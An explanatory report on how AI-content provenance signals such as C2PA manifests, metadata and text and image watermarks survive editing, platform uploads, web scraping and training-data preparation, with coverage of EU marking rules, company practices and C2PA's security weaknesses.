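# How well provenance signals survive AI data pipelines and model outputs

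## Kinds of provenance signal and the route they travel

A provenance signal is anything attached to a piece of content, or hidden inside it, that lets a machine tell where the content came from. AI companies put these signals on the text, images and sound their models produce, and European law has required them to do so since August 2026. Most public discussion is about readers who want to know whether something they see, such as a photograph, is real. Developers and auditors of AI models also want to use the signals to find synthetic material in the data on which the next model will train, and to tell which earlier model somebody used to build a new one. For those purposes, a signal has to last well beyond publication, through processing by people who did not have the signal in mind.

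Suppose a blogger asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and Anthropic's Claude for a paragraph on flood insurance to go below it. The picture has a signed record of origin stored in its file and a faint pattern in its pixels. The paragraph has a statistical pattern in its choice of words. The blogger cuts one sentence, rewords another, and publishes the text with the picture. The blog software makes a smaller copy of the picture and may drop the signed record in the process. Months later, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page. People assembling a dataset then extract the text, remove menus and duplicates, and scale the picture to a standard size. They may also have another model rewrite the text into cleaner prose.

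Then a developer trains a model on the result. Software splits the paragraph into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes (an English token averages about three quarters of a word), and turns the picture into a grid of numbers. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, uses enormous general collections of this kind. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained model with a much smaller, chosen set, which often includes another model's answers. In both phases the material ends up as small adjustments to the new model's parameters, and the model holds no file that anyone could inspect for a signed record. If the pattern in the paragraph's wording leaves any trace, which researchers call radioactivity, it is a slight bias in the new model's own choice of words.

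In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) divide the route of marked text into generation, transformation, storage and indexing, verification, and governance, and they point out that content may travel this route more than once. When a new model is trained on marked text, its answers also reach the web, with a new mark or none, and are crawled again. A test on fresh, unaltered output therefore measures only the upper limit of a detector's later performance.

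### Where each signal sits

The signed record on the picture is a C2PA manifest, which companies present to the public as a Content Credential. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, maintains an open standard for such records. According to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, software first computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short number that changes if the data change at all. It stores the hash with facts such as the generator's name and the time, then signs the bundle with the provider's private key. The hash is called the hard binding. Anyone can use the provider's public key to check that the record is intact and belongs to exactly this file.

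The manifest is stored in the file next to the pixel data, or sometimes in a separate "sidecar" file. A program that reads the pixels and writes a new file can drop the manifest without changing how the picture looks. An edited file that still has its old manifest fails the check, which shows that something changed, but a file that has lost its manifest looks like the billions of files that never had one. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Fritz notes that the standard does not require anyone to verify the statement itself.

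Plain metadata is stored in the same part of the file as a manifest but has no signature. Formats such as JPEG and PNG can hold descriptive fields, including the IPTC fields that photo agencies use for captions and credits. One IPTC field can record that a trained algorithm produced the image. Anything that strips a manifest will usually strip these fields too. Anyone with a metadata editor can also delete the entry, or add it to a genuine photograph, without leaving a trace.

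A watermark is part of the content. In an image or recording, it consists of changes to pixel values or sound samples that are too small to notice but that the right detector can find. In text, only the words can be changed, so the generator uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose between next words that would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Someone with the key can later check whether a long run of these choices matches it better than chance would explain. Because the mark is in the words, it survives copying and pasting. An image watermark can likewise survive a screenshot, which no manifest does. Changing the content gradually erases a watermark. A watermark also needs content that can vary without becoming wrong. After "Isaac Newton's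 most famous work was called Principia" there is only one right next word, so the generator has no choice to make. Exact code and factual prose carry weaker marks because they leave fewer choices.

A fingerprint is a compact description of an output that the provider keeps in a database, with nothing attached to the content itself. The provider later compares a suspect file against the entries. For text, a provider can log what the model wrote. (Fritz uses "fingerprinting" to mean detecting traces that a generator leaves unintentionally.) Good fingerprints still match after moderate changes to the file, but they work only if the database still exists and its owner agrees to search it. A fingerprint or a watermark can also serve as a soft binding, a link from a file stripped of its manifest to a stored copy of that manifest.

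These locations explain why providers combine signals. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the manifest carries the detail and the watermark remains when the metadata does not survive. The picture of the flooded street benefits from having both, but the paragraph carries only its watermark once it leaves Anthropic's servers, because loose text has no header to hold a manifest.

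### Three questions, and what would answer them

People use provenance signals to test whether an item is synthetic, whether a model was trained on a particular collection, and whether one model was derived from another. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be almost useless for the others.

For a single item, the evidence is a mark on that item, and two rates describe how well a detector finds such marks. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags. Both are needed because a detector that flags every item has a perfect true-positive rate. Results are usually reported as the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that, at a target false-positive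 rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Later sections use "survival" to mean the true-positive rate after a stated processing step.

Many papers instead give a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if no mark were present. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the passage is 99% likely to carry a mark. When marks are rare, the actual likelihood can be far lower. Phan and colleagues consider one million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 marked documents and 999 of the 999,000 unmarked ones, so only 47.4% of its alarms are correct. With OpenAI's 200-token figures, the same calculation gives 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about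 7% are correct. If 30% of the documents carried a mark, more than 99% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. Anyone filtering a crawl therefore needs some idea of how common marks are to interpret a detector's output.

Even a correct detection shows only that a model chose the wording. Anthropic's watermark attaches to every word that Claude chooses, so a person's essay that Claude has translated carries the full watermark, while one that Claude has only proofread may carry too little to detect. The translation's wording is synthetic but its ideas are human, so whether it belongs in a training set depends on why the developer wants to exclude synthetic text.

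To find out whether a model was trained on a marked collection, a tester needs the model's outputs or access to its internal probabilities, and looks there for a trace of the key. A single output shows almost nothing, so collection-level tests pool weak evidence from many items. Suppose that training on marked text shifted the detector's score by a tenth of a standard deviation per output, which is too little to see against ordinary variation. Averaged over 2,500 independent outputs, the same shift is five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a result that high about once in 3.5 million tries. This calculation holds only if the outputs are independent. Phan and colleagues warn that it must account for repeated prompts, duplicated content and correlated transformations, and a tester who ignores them will get a p-value that greatly overstates the evidence.

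Showing that one model descends from another takes a further step. A trace of Claude's key in a new model would show that Claude's text had reached the training data, but not that the developer got it directly from Claude, because a large crawl gathers plenty of Claude's prose from blogs like the one above. Descent can occur through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. It can also start from the parameters of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and change. If the developer then never uses watermarked text, a search for watermarks would find nothing, however closely the two models are related. The evidence would have to come from their parameters or behaviour.

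### Ordinary loss and deliberate removal

Routine editing and processing often remove provenance signals unintentionally. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that break image metadata. For text, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and mixing with other writing, and adds that a short passage may never have held a readable mark.

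People can also deliberately remove a mark, or forge one by copying it onto content the model never produced. Deliberate removal often uses the same operations as ordinary processing. A dataset builder paraphrases web text to improve it, and a developer hiding distillation paraphrases a rival's outputs to remove the marks, possibly with the same software. The two differ in which content they affect. Ordinary processing removes marks more or less regardless of what an investigator hopes to find, so the investigator can use a measured survival rate to correct for the loss. If 60% of marks survive a step, for example, the investigator can scale up an estimate of how much marked text went in. Deliberate removal targets exactly the content that matters, and the person doing it can continue until the mark is gone, so a survival rate measured under ordinary processing doesn't apply. A missing mark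 is weak evidence in both cases, and I would say it is close to no evidence where somebody had a motive to remove it.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", with the important qualification "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker attributes the extra four months to an amending law, the AI Omnibus, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Content from before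 those dates may carry marks, but the Act did not require any.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the working detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Signatories add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video, and text inside a container such as a PDF. The press-industry body IPTC reads the metadata requirement as one that only C2PA can meet, so IPTC's own unsigned fields would not be enough. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is compulsory above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and do not satisfy the Code by themselves. Providers that log outputs must limit how long they keep the logs, so a log may be gone by the time anyone audits a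 training set built from the same text.

The Code treats robustness to ordinary processing separately from robustness to attack. Ordinary processing includes recompression, screenshots, cropping, file format changes, and printing and scanning. For text, it includes word substitution, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification. The Code sets no numeric threshold for either category, and companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so an outsider can infer very little from a company's signature about what a particular mark will survive. Including paraphrase is ambitious. According to Rijo's account of OpenAI's test results, the text pattern mostly disappears when somebody rewords or translates the passage, and a company whose mark fails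 this way has to rely on the qualifier "technically feasible".

Signatories also meet the requirements through their techniques combined, so an image whose manifest breaks at upload can still pass if its watermark survives. Plain text has no second layer if the first fails.

The Code's requirements weaken further along the route. Signatories promise their best efforts to keep existing metadata when their own systems transform a file, but the Code only encourages companies that run platforms or search engines to preserve it. None of the commitments covers the preparation of training data. However, a company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still reads content marked under the old one, which helps anyone examining an old dataset.

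### Who marks what in December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the part of the Code that covers providers, according to the European Commission. Their practice still differs by medium and by country.

Google watermarks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video with SynthID, a system from its DeepMind laboratory, according to Information Age. The production version of Gemini uses SynthID, and Google has open-sourced the text method (InfoQ, 2026). Other companies have since adopted SynthID, including two of Google's main competitors.

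OpenAI began attaching C2PA manifests to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, through which other companies' software calls its models. Supported audio followed in July. On 5 October OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with a rollout over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. Rijo quotes the company as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". A paragraph that ChatGPT writes for a user in Ohio therefore has no watermark by default. For anyone assembling an English-language training set, this is probably the largest single gap in coverage (the share of all synthetic content that had a readable mark when a model made it).

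Anthropic took the opposite course because it had no durable way of confining the mark to one region. Its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, applies worldwide to supported models, in its own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, are an exception. Their output may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most likely next word. This exception matters for tracing data because people who generate training data in bulk often raise the temperature to get variety. Files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images, get a C2PA manifest. Anthropic lists no pixel watermark for them, so a screenshot of such an image would apparently carry no signal.

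Outsiders can check very little of the text marking themselves. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal is the basis for this family of watermarks, said he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

Meta's researchers have published watermarking code for others to use, including AudioSeal for speech and Video Seal for video, but this does not prove that Meta's own products use those tools. InfoQ reports that Meta puts C2PA metadata on synthetic media as one of its signals. By signing the Code, Meta has also committed to watermarking longer text, though this does not establish which of its systems already do so. Meta has also released open-weight language models. The sampling software adds a SynthID-style text watermark as it picks each word, and the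 watermark is not part of the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads the parameters can therefore run them with ordinary sampling code and produce unwatermarked text, whatever the provider's policy.

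## Credentials and metadata through upload, download and conversion

A C2PA manifest survives only if every program that handles the file either leaves the bytes unchanged or writes a new manifest. A picture usually passes through several programs that do neither on its way from a publisher to a crawler. The standard's designers knew this, but they aimed its protections at people who change the file or its record and pass the result off as the original, rather than at the loss of the manifest.

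### The parts of a manifest

*Content Credentials*, a review of the standard (Wersényi and Koech, 2026), describes a hierarchy that begins with assertions. Each assertion is one statement about the file and has a label, such as "c2pa.actions" for what a tool did to the picture or "c2pa.ingredient" for another file that went into it. For the picture of the flooded street, OpenAI's software would write an assertion that it created the image and include an entry from IPTC's standard vocabulary meaning that a trained algorithm produced it. Another assertion contains the hard binding, which is the hash of the file's bytes.

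The claim ties these assertions together, and the software signs the claim with a private key. The claim, signature and assertions make up the manifest. If someone changes "made by an algorithm" to "taken with a camera", that assertion no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to match would require a new signature, and a forger does not have OpenAI's key.

A validator, the program that checks a manifest, must also identify the signing key's holder. A certificate, like those used by secure websites, links the public key to a named holder, and a certificate authority vouches for the link. C2PA maintains a Trust List of approved authorities that all validators must recognise. The holder is normally a product rather than a person. IPTC (2026) explains that, as of July 2026, only hardware and software tools can sign manifests, so a publisher that wants its own name in the record adds a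 separate identity assertion with a second certificate. A time-stamp authority can also issue a dated token as evidence of when the claim was signed.

The hash cannot cover the entire file, because the manifest that contains the hash is part of the file. The software therefore leaves out a stretch of bytes, called the exclusion range. The hash does not protect anything in that range, and some products put more than the manifest there.

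If the blogger then crops the picture in Photoshop and exports it, C2PA's implementation guidance says the editing tool should add a new manifest to the file's manifest store, the container for all of its manifests, and keep the old one. The new manifest records the crop, lists the original picture as an ingredient, and contains a signed hash of the cropped file. The original hash doesn't match the cropped file, but the original signature is still valid, so anyone can read that an OpenAI model generated the picture. C2PA advises tools to add a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because each signature takes work and a long chain is harder to validate. A tool may also remove an assertion, such as a location, if the new manifest records the removal.

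### One JPEG after ordinary handling

A JPEG consists of segments. Some contain the compressed picture and others contain descriptive data, including the manifest store. Whether the flooded-street JPEG keeps its manifest store depends on how a program treats segments it isn't written to handle.

| What someone does to the file | What the new file contains | What a validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it byte for byte | Everything, unchanged | A valid manifest |
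| Resizes or re-encodes it with software that writes only the segments it recognises | New picture data, no manifest | Nothing |
| Resizes or re-encodes it with software that carries unknown segments across | New picture data, old manifest | An invalid manifest, because the hash does not match |
| Resizes it with software that supports C2PA | New picture data, old manifest and a new one | A valid manifest from the resizing software |
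| Takes a screenshot | A new picture of the screen | Nothing |

A file manager can copy an image without losing its C2PA manifest, even if it doesn't support C2PA or JPEG. A sophisticated photo library can destroy the manifest by re-saving the image at the same size and nearly the same quality. The hash stops matching even when a viewer would never notice the change.

Someone sorting a collection will therefore find files with no manifest, an invalid manifest, or a valid manifest from a later signer. A missing manifest is the least informative of the three. In *C2PA and media authentication*, Epstein warns digital investigators that a missing manifest does not show that a file is authentic or free of AI generation.

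An invalid manifest can still be evidence that an image is synthetic, and software that treats "invalid" as "no information" discards that evidence. In the table's third row, OpenAI's signature on its claim is still valid, and only the match between the claim and the file's current bytes has failed. A court should not accept this as proof, since someone could have moved the manifest from a different picture. But a developer filtering synthetic images out of a training set can reasonably exclude the image, because innocent resizing is a much more likely explanation than a transplanted manifest, and a wrong guess loses only one photograph.

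A valid manifest from a later signer can lack a picture's early history, including its AI origin. If the signer kept the chain of ingredients, the AI origin can still be read. However, IPTC currently recommends that news publishers use "clean slate stamping", which means stripping all C2PA data at publication and signing a new manifest with only what they are willing to vouch for. It recommends this because few tools yet handle redaction well, and an old manifest might expose a source's location. The AI declaration then survives only if the publisher chooses to repeat it.

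Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated images that carry both a cryptographically valid manifest attributing them to a human and a watermark indicating AI origin, a conflict they call an "Integrity Clash". This can happen because neither check takes the other's result into account. Anyone who relies on manifests to identify human-made images should also run the available watermark detectors on them.

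### What platforms label and what they pass on

The first loss can happen on the publisher's own site. Publishing software makes several sizes of each picture, and the delivery network that sends them to readers may strip metadata. Most of these networks have a setting to keep it, according to IPTC, but each size needs its own signature. A publisher can prevent these losses with some effort, but has no control over the file afterwards.

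PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports a two-week trial of a Digimarc browser extension that displays credentials on web images. PetaPixel found it "mostly useless" but blamed the patchy rollout of C2PA rather than the extension. The trial could not distinguish images that had lost a manifest from those that never had one.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a more controlled test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. These platforms had all promised to label such material, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

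In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then used the results to work out which signals each platform was reading.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Signals the platform picked up |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests from Google and OpenAI, but not the unsigned IPTC field |
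| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field on some Meta images, apparently not C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two thirds of the files in Indicator's test, but they missed different ones. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but could not interpret the more complex assertions in Google's manifests. These gaps would explain both scores if the three companies' tools supplied roughly equal numbers of files. IPTC adds that Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform that reads manifests may read only some of them.

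LinkedIn's missing third therefore seems to result from metadata that was never added at the source. InfoQ lists C2PA metadata among Meta's signals, but Indicator found in March that Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding it to images and videos from meta.ai. IPTC found only its own unsigned field there. IPTC advises generators to write the declaration in both C2PA metadata and the IPTC field, which would take almost no effort and would have helped on at least three of the five platforms.

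Labelling also varied with the device Indicator used for the upload, possibly because some apps recompress files before sending them. A platform that shows no label may still have found a manifest. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying anything.

All these percentages come from a few hundred posts that journalists made with three companies' tools, so they are poor estimates of how much of a platform's AI content is labelled. They also predate several changes. For example, YouTube has since begun labelling AI-generated videos automatically, and its label becomes permanent when C2PA metadata shows that the content is fully AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

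A platform can label an image as having credentials while serving a file without the manifest, which is the larger problem for anyone assembling a dataset. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and clicking it brings up the tool and the certificate holder. But IPTC reports that the image LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest, so a validator finds no credentials in that copy, which is also the one a crawler gets. LinkedIn tied for first place in Indicator's audit, yet if IPTC's observation holds across the site, a collection of images scraped from LinkedIn would contain no manifests. The crawler would have to record the pin from the page, and dataset tools commonly discard even the metadata that arrives in the file.

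Numbers for downloaded files are much harder to find than numbers for labels. Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a marketing company's guide that draws on other people's research, says that most major platforms normally read the manifest to apply a label and then strip it, and names Instagram and X among those that strip it. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's overview, relays a June 2026 test by a firm called AI Identifiers in which three of nine platforms accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation steps or old publishing systems that strip metadata. I would put little weight on this figure, because Rubinlake does not name the platforms and a platform that accepts a signed file may not pass it on intact. All this evidence points in the same direction, but it does not provide a survival rate that could be used to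 correct a count.

### Finding a lost manifest again

When a file's manifest has been stripped, the C2PA standard uses a soft binding, which is a watermark or fingerprint, to find a stored copy. The provider keeps these copies in an online database called a manifest repository. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes C2PA, calls manifests with this backup "Durable Content Credentials".

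Suppose the flooded-street JPEG had a watermark containing an identifier and then lost its manifest in an upload. A validator reads the identifier from the pixels and uses it to retrieve the stored manifest, with OpenAI's original signature, from the repository. This recovers the whole record, including the tool, the time, the declaration of AI origin and any earlier ingredients, which would not fit in a watermark.

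Recovering a manifest does not restore the hard binding, because the stored hash belongs to the original file and the uploaded copy has different bytes. The investigator learns that a very similar picture once had this manifest, but cannot tell from the manifest what has happened to the picture since. Someone may have added a car to a photo of a flood, for example. This matters a great deal for evidence in court, but hardly matters for deciding whether an image is synthetic, because a small edit does not make a generated picture human-made. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* suggests that display tools should distinguish high-confidence from lower-confidence provenance signals, and a recovered manifest for an altered file seems to belong in the lower group.

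Recovery also requires that the watermark still be readable and that the repository still exist and respond. Whether the watermark is readable depends heavily on its type and on how the picture has been processed. IPTC notes that repositories can be costly to maintain and that the watermarking systems are commercial products, so a dataset builder looking up pictures from ten years ago would depend on a company having continued to pay for its servers.

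The validator must also know which repository to query. IPTC says the specification currently requires it to query every watermarking system on C2PA's approved list, one after another. That is tolerable for a single news photograph, but much less so for a billion crawled images. A proposed shortcut adds a second, open watermark that only identifies which proprietary system to query. Adobe's TrustMark can do this, and C2PA's guidance describes the method, but the technical specification did not include it as of July. Because TrustMark's design is public, anyone can work out how to remove it, and IPTC recommends it only as protection against accidental loss.

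Finally, the match must be correct. Watermark and fingerprint detectors make statistical decisions, so they sometimes attach another picture's history to an image. If a system made one false match per million unmarked images, a crawl of a billion such images would produce about 1,000 wrong histories. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail with each manifest so that a person or program can compare the two pictures, which catches most accidental mismatches with little effort.

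IPTC cites Google's Gemini, which adds both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to its images, as an example of the durable approach. But even when a file carries both signals, the watermark can restore a lost manifest only if it leads to a stored copy. A watermark that identifies only the generator still shows that the image is synthetic, which may be all a dataset builder wants.

### Weak points in the validation itself

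In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a valid result is correct, as this section has so far assumed. They describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is from the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They also used formal methods, which check mathematically whether a protocol guarantees what its designers intend.

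They found that C2PA met none of five security goals. Two are promises in the specification, that validators should detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the file outside the exclusion range. The team added three goals that it considers essential for any such system: the signing tool and the validator should agree on the time stamp, different validators should reach the same verdict on the same file, and a change to any bit should be detectable.

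When a signing key leaks or is misused, its owner can revoke the certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check for revocation. In 2025 a photographer known as Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken. Nikon paused its service and revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested two certified validators on an AI image with one of these Nikon signatures. Adobe's tool marked the signature valid and Verifieddit marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

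A time stamp's token covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the token, so someone can replace it. The researchers changed the date on an image this way, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores the GPS location in the exclusion range so that users can remove it later. The researchers wrote a false location there, and a certified validator displayed it, also without a warning.

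A file can also stop validating without being altered. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. An older edition of C2PA's security document says that manifests remain verifiable indefinitely, even after certificates expire, but the Arizona image did not remain verifiable in practice. Training collections often contain files that are years old, so their builders should expect some "invalid" results unrelated to editing and should record the reason for each failure with the result.

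C2PA has fixed part of this. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns, and the team attributes the failures to weaknesses in versions 2.2 through 2.4. IPTC, by contrast, says that recent versions have dealt with the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure time stamps. But requiring a time stamp does not prevent someone from swapping it, so the formal analysis is more convincing on this point. The certification programme offers little extra assurance, because it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and does not examine source code.

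The risk of forgery depends on what the manifest contains. Forgers have an obvious reason to falsely label an image "taken with a camera", and the Nikon case shows that this is possible. They have fewer reasons to forge a "made by AI" label, though someone might do it to discredit a real photograph. Developers can therefore rely on AI declarations to remove synthetic images more safely than they can rely on camera signatures to collect guaranteed human photographs.

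### Whether a missing manifest means anything

The US think tank RAND made a broader objection in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, published in June 2026. According to Makeinfluence's summary, RAND argues that C2PA succeeds only if everyone involved, from the camera to the final display, consistently follows the standard, which it considers unrealistic on an open internet where most platforms recompress uploads. The platform tests support RAND's factual claims. LinkedIn, for example, has put considerable work into showing credentials but still serves pictures without them.

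C2PA's defenders can fairly say that the standard never promised that metadata would persist. C2PA's security document acknowledges that the design does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest and aims only to prevent unauthorised tampering. IPTC's July list of questions similarly calls the metadata "removable by design" because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it, and forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control. On this view, RAND has criticised C2PA for failing to meet a goal that C2PA did not set.

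That defence works only if nobody treats a missing manifest as evidence, but in the same answer IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, had already observed in 2025 that the absence of C2PA metadata can lower trust in content. If ordinary tools may strip manifests for good reasons, genuine photographs will lack them as often as deceptive ones, and suspicion will fall mainly on people whose software or platform removed the data without telling them.

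The absence of a manifest is weak evidence that an image in a training set is genuine. Suppose that 30% of the images in a crawl are synthetic, that one in twenty of those still has a manifest declaring its AI origin, and that no genuine photograph has one. A developer who removes every image with such a declaration removes 1.5% of the collection, and 28.9% of the remaining images are synthetic. If half of the synthetic images had kept their manifests, the remaining share would still be about 18%.

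## What scraping and dataset preparation remove

Metawatch, IPTC's monthly crawl of news sites, found a C2PA manifest on about one in 450 of the main photographs it collected from news articles in July 2026. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports 15 manifests, four of them on IPTC's own website, among 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one no longer matched its picture, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none came directly from a camera maker.

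By 1 November, the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images (about 40), according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). In the same crawl, 9.9% of images had at least one unsigned IPTC field, usually something like a credit or a date.

These figures are not survival rates. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher and one lead photograph from each article. Lead photographs are the most likely to have come from an agency with their credits intact, so the IPTC figure is probably higher than it would be for all photographs on news sites. The bias is harder to judge for manifests, because most news photographs probably never had one, and IPTC says its crawler can hardly distinguish a stripped file from one that never had metadata. Still, a dataset builder downloads the same files, so half a percent is a reasonable guess at what to expect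 from news sites.

Delivery networks probably account for some of the loss. In IPTC's *CDN analysis*, 4.8% of images served through Fastly and 7.4% served through Cloudflare had any IPTC field, compared with 12.8% where the crawler identified no network. Publishers choose their networks, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the publishers that use each one. But 87% of images had no fields even where no network was identified, so most of the metadata must be missing before images reach a network, because of the publisher's own software or something earlier. Publishers can fix this, as USA Today's images show: none had credits in a 2019 study, but 95% of its lead photographs did in a 2026 crawl. Over four crawls in 2026, though, IPTC found that nine publishers began to show metadata and 18 stopped.

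### From a list of links to small JPEGs

Large image datasets usually start as lists of links. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for CommonPool, an open collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its builders searched web pages archived by the nonprofit Common Crawl for image tags. From each tag they took the image's address and its alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. They downloaded the images to filter them, but released only the addresses, alt text and some metadata. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool has to download the images again.

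For the flooded street, the list would hold the caption and the address of a resized copy on the blog's image server, but not the address of the page. Any "AI-generated" label beside the picture is therefore lost before the first download. Often the image's address doesn't identify the publisher either. Lee and colleagues found that 27% of samples from CommonPool's 50 largest domains pointed to a content delivery network. They recommend that datasets include the page address.

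The links in the list also go out of date. Lee and colleagues could still download images from 9.8 million of the 12.8 million links in CommonPool's smallest version, and a site owner may have replaced the picture at any of those addresses. Two developers who start from the same list can therefore end up with different files containing different signals, so a survival rate measured on one download of CommonPool may be wrong for another.

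Most of the damage to files happens in the download tool. CommonPool's builders used img2dataset, a free program that downloads, resizes and packages images from a list. The builders of a similar collection used it too, and *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that ten machines could fetch five billion images in a week. At that scale nobody looks at individual files, so the default settings matter a great deal. By default, img2dataset fits each picture into a 256-by-256-pixel square with white borders and saves it as a JPEG at quality 95. It re-encodes even pictures that need no resizing. *DataComp* (2023), the project behind CommonPool, instead capped the longest side at 512 pixels, and its download settings also blur faces.

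A C2PA manifest probably does not survive re-encoding by img2dataset. The tool's documentation doesn't mention C2PA, but it refers readers to OpenCV for its format settings, and OpenCV's usual functions read only a file's pixels and write a new file from them. The `disable_all_reencoding` setting keeps the original files, including their manifests. The documentation recommends it only to people with plenty of storage, and its disk speed figures imply that originals take up about four times the space.

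The tool weakens a pixel watermark or removes it. If the flooded-street picture measures 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, DataComp's size cap reduces it to one-ninth as many pixels, and img2dataset's default size reduces it to one thirty-sixth. Both then compress the smaller image again.

The tool saves a record with each image, containing its address, caption, original dimensions, a SHA-256 hash of the file as downloaded, and the Exif data, where cameras store settings and dates. Some plain metadata therefore outlasts the original file. Lee and colleagues found a filled-in Exif copyright field for 2.27% of the English-language samples they examined. The IPTC field that declares AI origin is not part of Exif, so the record probably omits it. The hash can confirm a match if the publisher or generator kept an identical file, but it cannot replace the hard binding, because it covers the whole file and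 the hard binding excludes the manifest.

Finally, img2dataset can pack the images into shards, which are archives of 10,000 items each by default. Packing copies the bytes unchanged, but a developer who later moves only the pictures and captions into another format loses the record.

### Encoding pictures for training

Many image generators train on latents instead of pixels. A latent is a much smaller grid of numbers that a separate network, called an autoencoder, makes from a picture and can turn back into a close copy. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image generator, reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to about one forty-eighth as many numbers as the original. Developers can compute the latents once, store them and train from the stored copies. An investigator has to decode stored latents into pictures before looking for a watermark.

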